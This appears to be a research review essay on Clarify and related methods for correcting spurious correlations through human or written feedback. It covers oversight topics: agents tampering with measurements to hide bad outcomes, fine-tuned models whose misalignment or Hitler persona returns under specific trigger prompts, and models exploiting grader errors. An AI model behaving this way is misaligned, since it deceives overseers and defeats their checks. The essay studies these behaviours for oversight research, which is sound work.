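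The original classifier misclassified nearly four fifths of the images in Clarify's minority splits, so a substantial share may have wrong labels. The exact share is unknown because the researchers selected these splits differently. Wrong labels cannot explain all the errors, though. Every model that Volkov and colleagues tested got fewer than half of the images with conflicting old and new labels right, even when scored by the new labels, which suggests that many of these images are also difficult.

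### Earlier spurious features in ImageNet

Earlier papers had reported spurious correlations in ImageNet, although Lee and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, none were previously known. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which their paper cites, found 322 spurious features in 233 ImageNet classes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) also reported some for a CLIP model, including babies' faces in the class "baby pacifier". Lee and colleagues may still have been the first to identify these particular 31 weaknesses.

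Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter test. They split a class's score into components that correspond to different visual patterns, and a person looked at the ten most suspicious components for each class. This took about 45 seconds per class, or some 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researchers called a feature harmful if it was enough to trigger the class without the object, and checked this with real photographs. For instance, four ImageNet classifiers labeled pictures of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird".

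Clarify shows the user only images that belong to a class, so it can reveal that a classifier misses hummingbirds when there is no feeder, but not that it labels empty feeders as hummingbirds. Testing whether the classifier labels building interiors without a sliding door as "sliding door" would have given stronger evidence that it uses the setting as a shortcut.

### What the person adds

Writing the phrases by hand takes time, so Lee and colleagues compared their ImageNet phrases with those of Bias-to-Text, an automated method. It extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images and ranks them by how much more similar they are to those images than to correctly classified ones. The original classifier scored 45.2% on the minority splits produced by the top keyword for each class, compared with 21.1% on Clarify's, so the keywords were worse at finding the images it failed on. Retraining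 with the keywords lowered accuracy on their splits from 45.2% to 44.3%, while retraining with Clarify's phrases raised accuracy on their splits from 21.1% to 28.7%.

The keywords show some of what went wrong. For "bighorn", a wild sheep, the top keyword was "goat", which nearly describes the animal itself. For "spotlight", it was "street lamp", which matched only one image. More promising candidates appeared further down the lists, such as "soldier", which matched eight pictures of rifles that the classifier had all got wrong. A person could have picked that word, which supports the researchers' view that automated methods need human oversight.

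But the experiment does not isolate the person's contribution. Clarify's ImageNet interface generates keyword suggestions with a procedure based on Bias-to-Text, but ranks them by error score. Clarify's advantage could therefore come from the better ranking, the person, or both. Retraining with Clarify's top-ranked keyword for each class, without human review, would have separated these two effects. The experiment also tested each method on its own slices, and the higher starting accuracy on the Bias-to-Text slices left less room for improvement. A fairer test would have measured both retrained classifiers on the same images.

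## How far this helps people oversee what models learn

### Two meanings of "scalable"

Lee and colleagues call Clarify "scalable" because each annotation is a phrase, which takes the same few minutes to write whether a class has a hundred training images or a million.

Research on scalable oversight addresses a different problem, how to supervise models that may be more capable than their supervisors. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, distinguish two forms of this problem. In one, no person can judge an output well. In the other, an expert could judge any single output, but the model produces far more than the few available experts can read. Clarify helps with a problem of quantity. Anyone can see whether a bird is standing in front of trees, but annotating every photograph costs too much. None of its experiments required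 people to correct a classifier whose answers they could not check themselves.

Lee and colleagues propose extending the approach to large language models, whose behaviour is hard to predict before training, but they did not test this. Users would criticise a trained model's mistakes, which might make powerful models easier to align with the needs of particular users and communities without extensive annotation. They expect the main difficulty to be designing an interface that quickly shows users how the model behaves overall and helps them give specific, usable feedback. They also suggest, without testing it, that experts could contribute more of what they know through longer written comments or a dialogue with the model.

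### What the correction depends on

Clarify needs trustworthy labels on its held-out data. Without them, a defensible answer can end up among the errors, as the "sliding door" class showed. The opposite mistake is more serious for oversight. If a language model writes a convincing but false report and the person labelling it approves it, an interface like Clarify's would place the report among the successes, where no user would look for a fault.

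The held-out data must also include cases where the intended feature or the spurious one appears without the other. If every held-out X-ray of a collapsed lung shows a drain, a classifier that relies only on drains classifies them all correctly, and the user has no errors to describe.

Clarify requires people to see the pattern in a model's errors and describe it briefly. Someone can scan forty photographs of birds in seconds and notice the trees. But forty stories of a thousand words each take hours to read, and the weak ones may share a fault of pacing or logic that no single phrase captures. Lee and colleagues accept that Clarify can help only with failures a person can describe concisely.

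Finally, the retrained model must not replace one shortcut with another. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows that this can happen. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for named concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and then computes the label from those scores, so a person can see which concepts it uses. Enouen and Galhotra removed background concepts from such a model trained on Waterbirds and retrained it in the ordinary way. "Water" and "bamboo" then appeared among its five most important concepts for waterbirds and landbirds.

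Clarify's classifiers come with no such list. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy would show whether a classifier had gone back to relying on the background, because the groups are defined by background. The ImageNet study has no equivalent check, so accuracy on the 31 minority splits could rise even if the classifier had adopted a shortcut that nobody had identified.

### When the labelled data shows no errors

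Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address the case where the intended and spurious features coincide in every labelled example. Their method, ACE, needs a pool of unlabelled examples in which the features sometimes differ. It trains two or more classifiers to predict the known labels, finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree there more confidently. For two classifiers with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the extra loss is:

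(1/k) Σ over A [ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂)] + (1/k) Σ over B [ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂)]

Set A contains the k examples currently most likely to be labeled 0 by the first classifier and 1 by the second. Set B contains the k examples most likely to get the reverse. A person then needs only a few new labels to choose between the classifiers.

Lee's earlier method, "Diversify and Disambiguate", works best if the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled pool, whereas ACE assumes only that they differ on a minimum share of examples. But with that minimum set at 50%, ACE did best when the true share was at least 50% and poorly when it was lower.

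Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem from oversight research called measurement tampering. People know the results of an agent's actions only through measurements, and the agent may tamper with these to hide a bad outcome. In the trusted training data, the measurements are always accurate, so they look good exactly when the outcome is good. In the untrusted data, they can look good even when the outcome is bad, and the task is to distinguish real successes from faked ones.

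ACE did better than "Diversify and Disambiguate" on both datasets, and both methods beat the simple baselines. A method that probes the model for evidence of tampering did best, although ACE came within one percentage point of it on one dataset. ACE did not use the measurements in the untrusted data, so it might still work if an agent left no trace of failed attempts. The tests used small language models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

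Unlike Clarify, ACE does not need the labelled data to contain any errors. It still needs unlabelled cases where the features differ, and its classifiers may disagree over something irrelevant. It also does not describe the difference in words. A person could look at the examples the classifiers disagree on and describe them, as Clarify's users describe errors, but Daniels and colleagues did not try this.

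### Whether a person has to find the pattern

Enouen and Galhotra compared feedback from people with feedback from a language model. Their retraining method, CBDebug, starts from a list of unwanted concepts and measures how strongly each one appears in every training image. It then trains a predictor to distinguish the real dataset from a copy with shuffled labels, in which the concepts no longer predict the label. If η is the predicted probability that an image and its label come from the shuffled copy, the image receives the weight

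u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25, while for a waterbird in a forest η might be 0.8 and the weight 4. Like Clarify, CBDebug turns a few words into weights for the whole training set, but it needs no threshold. It also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into images with low weights. After this retraining, the five most important concepts for each Waterbirds class all described the birds themselves.

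Six people marked the unwanted concepts, and a language model did the same task separately. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for a concept bottleneck model built on CLIP. MetaShift is another image dataset with a known spurious correlation.

| Who marked the concepts, and how the model was retrained | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| People, ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 |
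| Language model, ordinary retraining | 38.0 | 83.0 |
| People, CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 |
| Language model, CBDebug | 58.3 | 87.5 |

The language model did about as well as the people. Its lead on Waterbirds is well within the variation between runs, since the standard deviation for the people's results was 16.2 points. But both had an easier task than Clarify's users, because they only had to pick from a list of roughly 10 to 30 concepts.

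*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the discovery step too, for text classifiers. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and the system checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. This check guards against mistaking a pattern that predicts a label for one the classifier uses. In a dataset of sentence pairs, for example, one pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten, but neither of the two classifiers tested relied on it.

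Ravuru and Srivastava also used the surviving patterns as group labels for deep feature reweighting. On CivilComments, where classifiers of toxic online comments tend to treat the mention of a demographic identity as a sign of toxicity, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The patterns covered six of the benchmark's eight identities but missed "male" and "female". The method can only find shortcuts that a short program can express, which excludes those based on topic or style. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might propose better candidates.

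These results strongly suggest that automated methods can also find shortcuts, but people still have to decide which features are legitimate. Enouen and Galhotra note that an expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept if they know it will remain reliable in practice. For example, a pond is an irrelevant cue if the classifier must recognise terrapins anywhere, but it is useful evidence in a survey of animals in their usual habitats.

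In a further test on CivilComments with a different retraining method, the patterns from UNMASK made the classifier more accurate than a simpler word-based approach did on harmless comments that mention each of the eight identities, but less accurate on toxic ones. The classifier raised fewer false alarms about people discussing their identity but missed more abuse aimed at them, and whoever runs the forum has to decide which error is worse.

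### Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

With language models, a phrase can influence what a model learns without being used to sort the data. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when the model is in use. The idea is that the model learns to behave this way only when asked.

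One of their experiments deals directly with a spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. Each prompt listed the review's topics, which made the shortcut easy to learn. The test data had the opposite correlation. With the best wording, training prompts that said reviews about ambiance had higher sentiment recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data.

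Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse, and specific wording worked better than vague wording. This control, which Clarify's user study lacked, is good evidence that the phrase's content mattered. But the developer must know about the unwanted behaviour before training, whereas Clarify's users discover it from a trained model's errors. The inoculated model also relied more on ambiance when a prompt told it to.

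Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious version of this weakness. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on questions unrelated to code. During training, the prompt called the model "a malicious, evil assistant". This suppressed the misbehaviour in standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when the test prompt called the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI". That harmless prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

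In another experiment, the training data led the model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. With no system prompt, most inoculated models did so in at most 1% of answers, but they nearly always did so when the training instruction reappeared. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

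The damage was smaller when the model trained on its own answers. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, this reduced GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers under the original instruction from about 22% to 12%, and eliminated them under two similar-looking prompts. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also helped, but did not solve the problem. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models. These fine-tuning experiments only approximate that training.

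The failure resembles that of a bird classifier tested only on matching backgrounds. Standard questions cannot reveal behaviour that depends on a cue in the training data unless they contain that cue. Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated this with recipes that were poisonous whenever they contained fish or seafood. After training on a set with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An overseer who didn't ask about fishing would have had no error to describe.

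### Written feedback on work that is slow to judge

Ye and Benton measured how much written feedback can reduce the number of expert judgements needed. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. A weaker model graded the outputs during training. This works at first, but the model being trained eventually exploits the grader's mistakes, so the grader's scores stay high or rise while the expert's fall. The system therefore collects new written assessments from the expert at intervals and uses them to improve the grader.

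Ye and Benton's baseline was to train each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. For the stories, adding guidance based on the expert's feedback to the grader's prompt achieved up to 35% of the baseline's improvement with about 50 times fewer judgements. Fine-tuning the grader on the feedback achieved about 80% with up to 20 times fewer. For the research plans, fine-tuning achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer judgements, while changing the prompt was no better than using the weak grader without feedback.

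In the story setting, a grader trained on the written feedback alone did as well as one that also received the scores. One trained only on the scores became unreliable within 200 training steps of every update. This supports Lee and colleagues' view that words carry more information than labels, but the score-only grader also worked differently, producing a number directly while the others wrote out an assessment first.

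Even with these savings, fine-tuning requires much more work than Clarify. The smallest runs began with 3,000 expert assessments, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each. Writing a phrase about a bird classifier's error for Clarify takes a few minutes. The stronger model that stood in for the expert also measured the final performance, so the results show agreement with that model and not with people.

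### Revising text instead of weights

Yoonho Lee's later work also uses written feedback, but without changing the model's weights. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses it to improve a piece of text, such as a prompt, the code for a drawing or the description of a molecule. A language model proposes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best one so far, picks the one it prefers and explains why. The system keeps that version and gives the language model all the explanations collected so far for its next attempt.

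Lee, Boen and Finn's case for text feedback is similar to the Clarify paper's. A comment such as "add a shadow to the unicorn's mane" specifies what to change, while a preference between two versions carries at most one bit of information. They compare such comments to a gradient, which gives the direction of improvement. They show mathematically that, under idealised assumptions, this kind of feedback can avoid the slowdown of undirected search in large spaces, but they offer the result as motivation, not a guarantee.

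The method was competitive with specialised ones. With Qwen3-8B, its prompts scored 60.0% on HoVer, a test of checking claims against retrieved documents, compared with 52.3% for the prompt-revision method GEPA and 38.7% for reinforcement learning. GEPA did better on some other tests. On a privacy test with GPT-4.1 mini, for example, GEPA scored 94.5% and this method scored 85.7%.

None of the feedback in these experiments came from people. GPT-5-mini judged the drawings, results on training examples guided the prompts, and chemistry software and databases provided the feedback on molecules. The loop could use a person's comments in the same way. A person can also read a revised prompt and undo a change, which is much harder with a model's weights. But the underlying model keeps the shortcuts it has learned, and the revised text may also score well because of a shortcut the evaluator uses.

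There is also some evidence that revising prompts achieves less than retraining. Ye and Benton gave GEPA the expert's feedback in their two settings. The revised prompts produced no improvement on the stories and a quarter of the possible improvement on the research plans. Fine-tuning the grader had achieved all of the possible improvement on the research plans.
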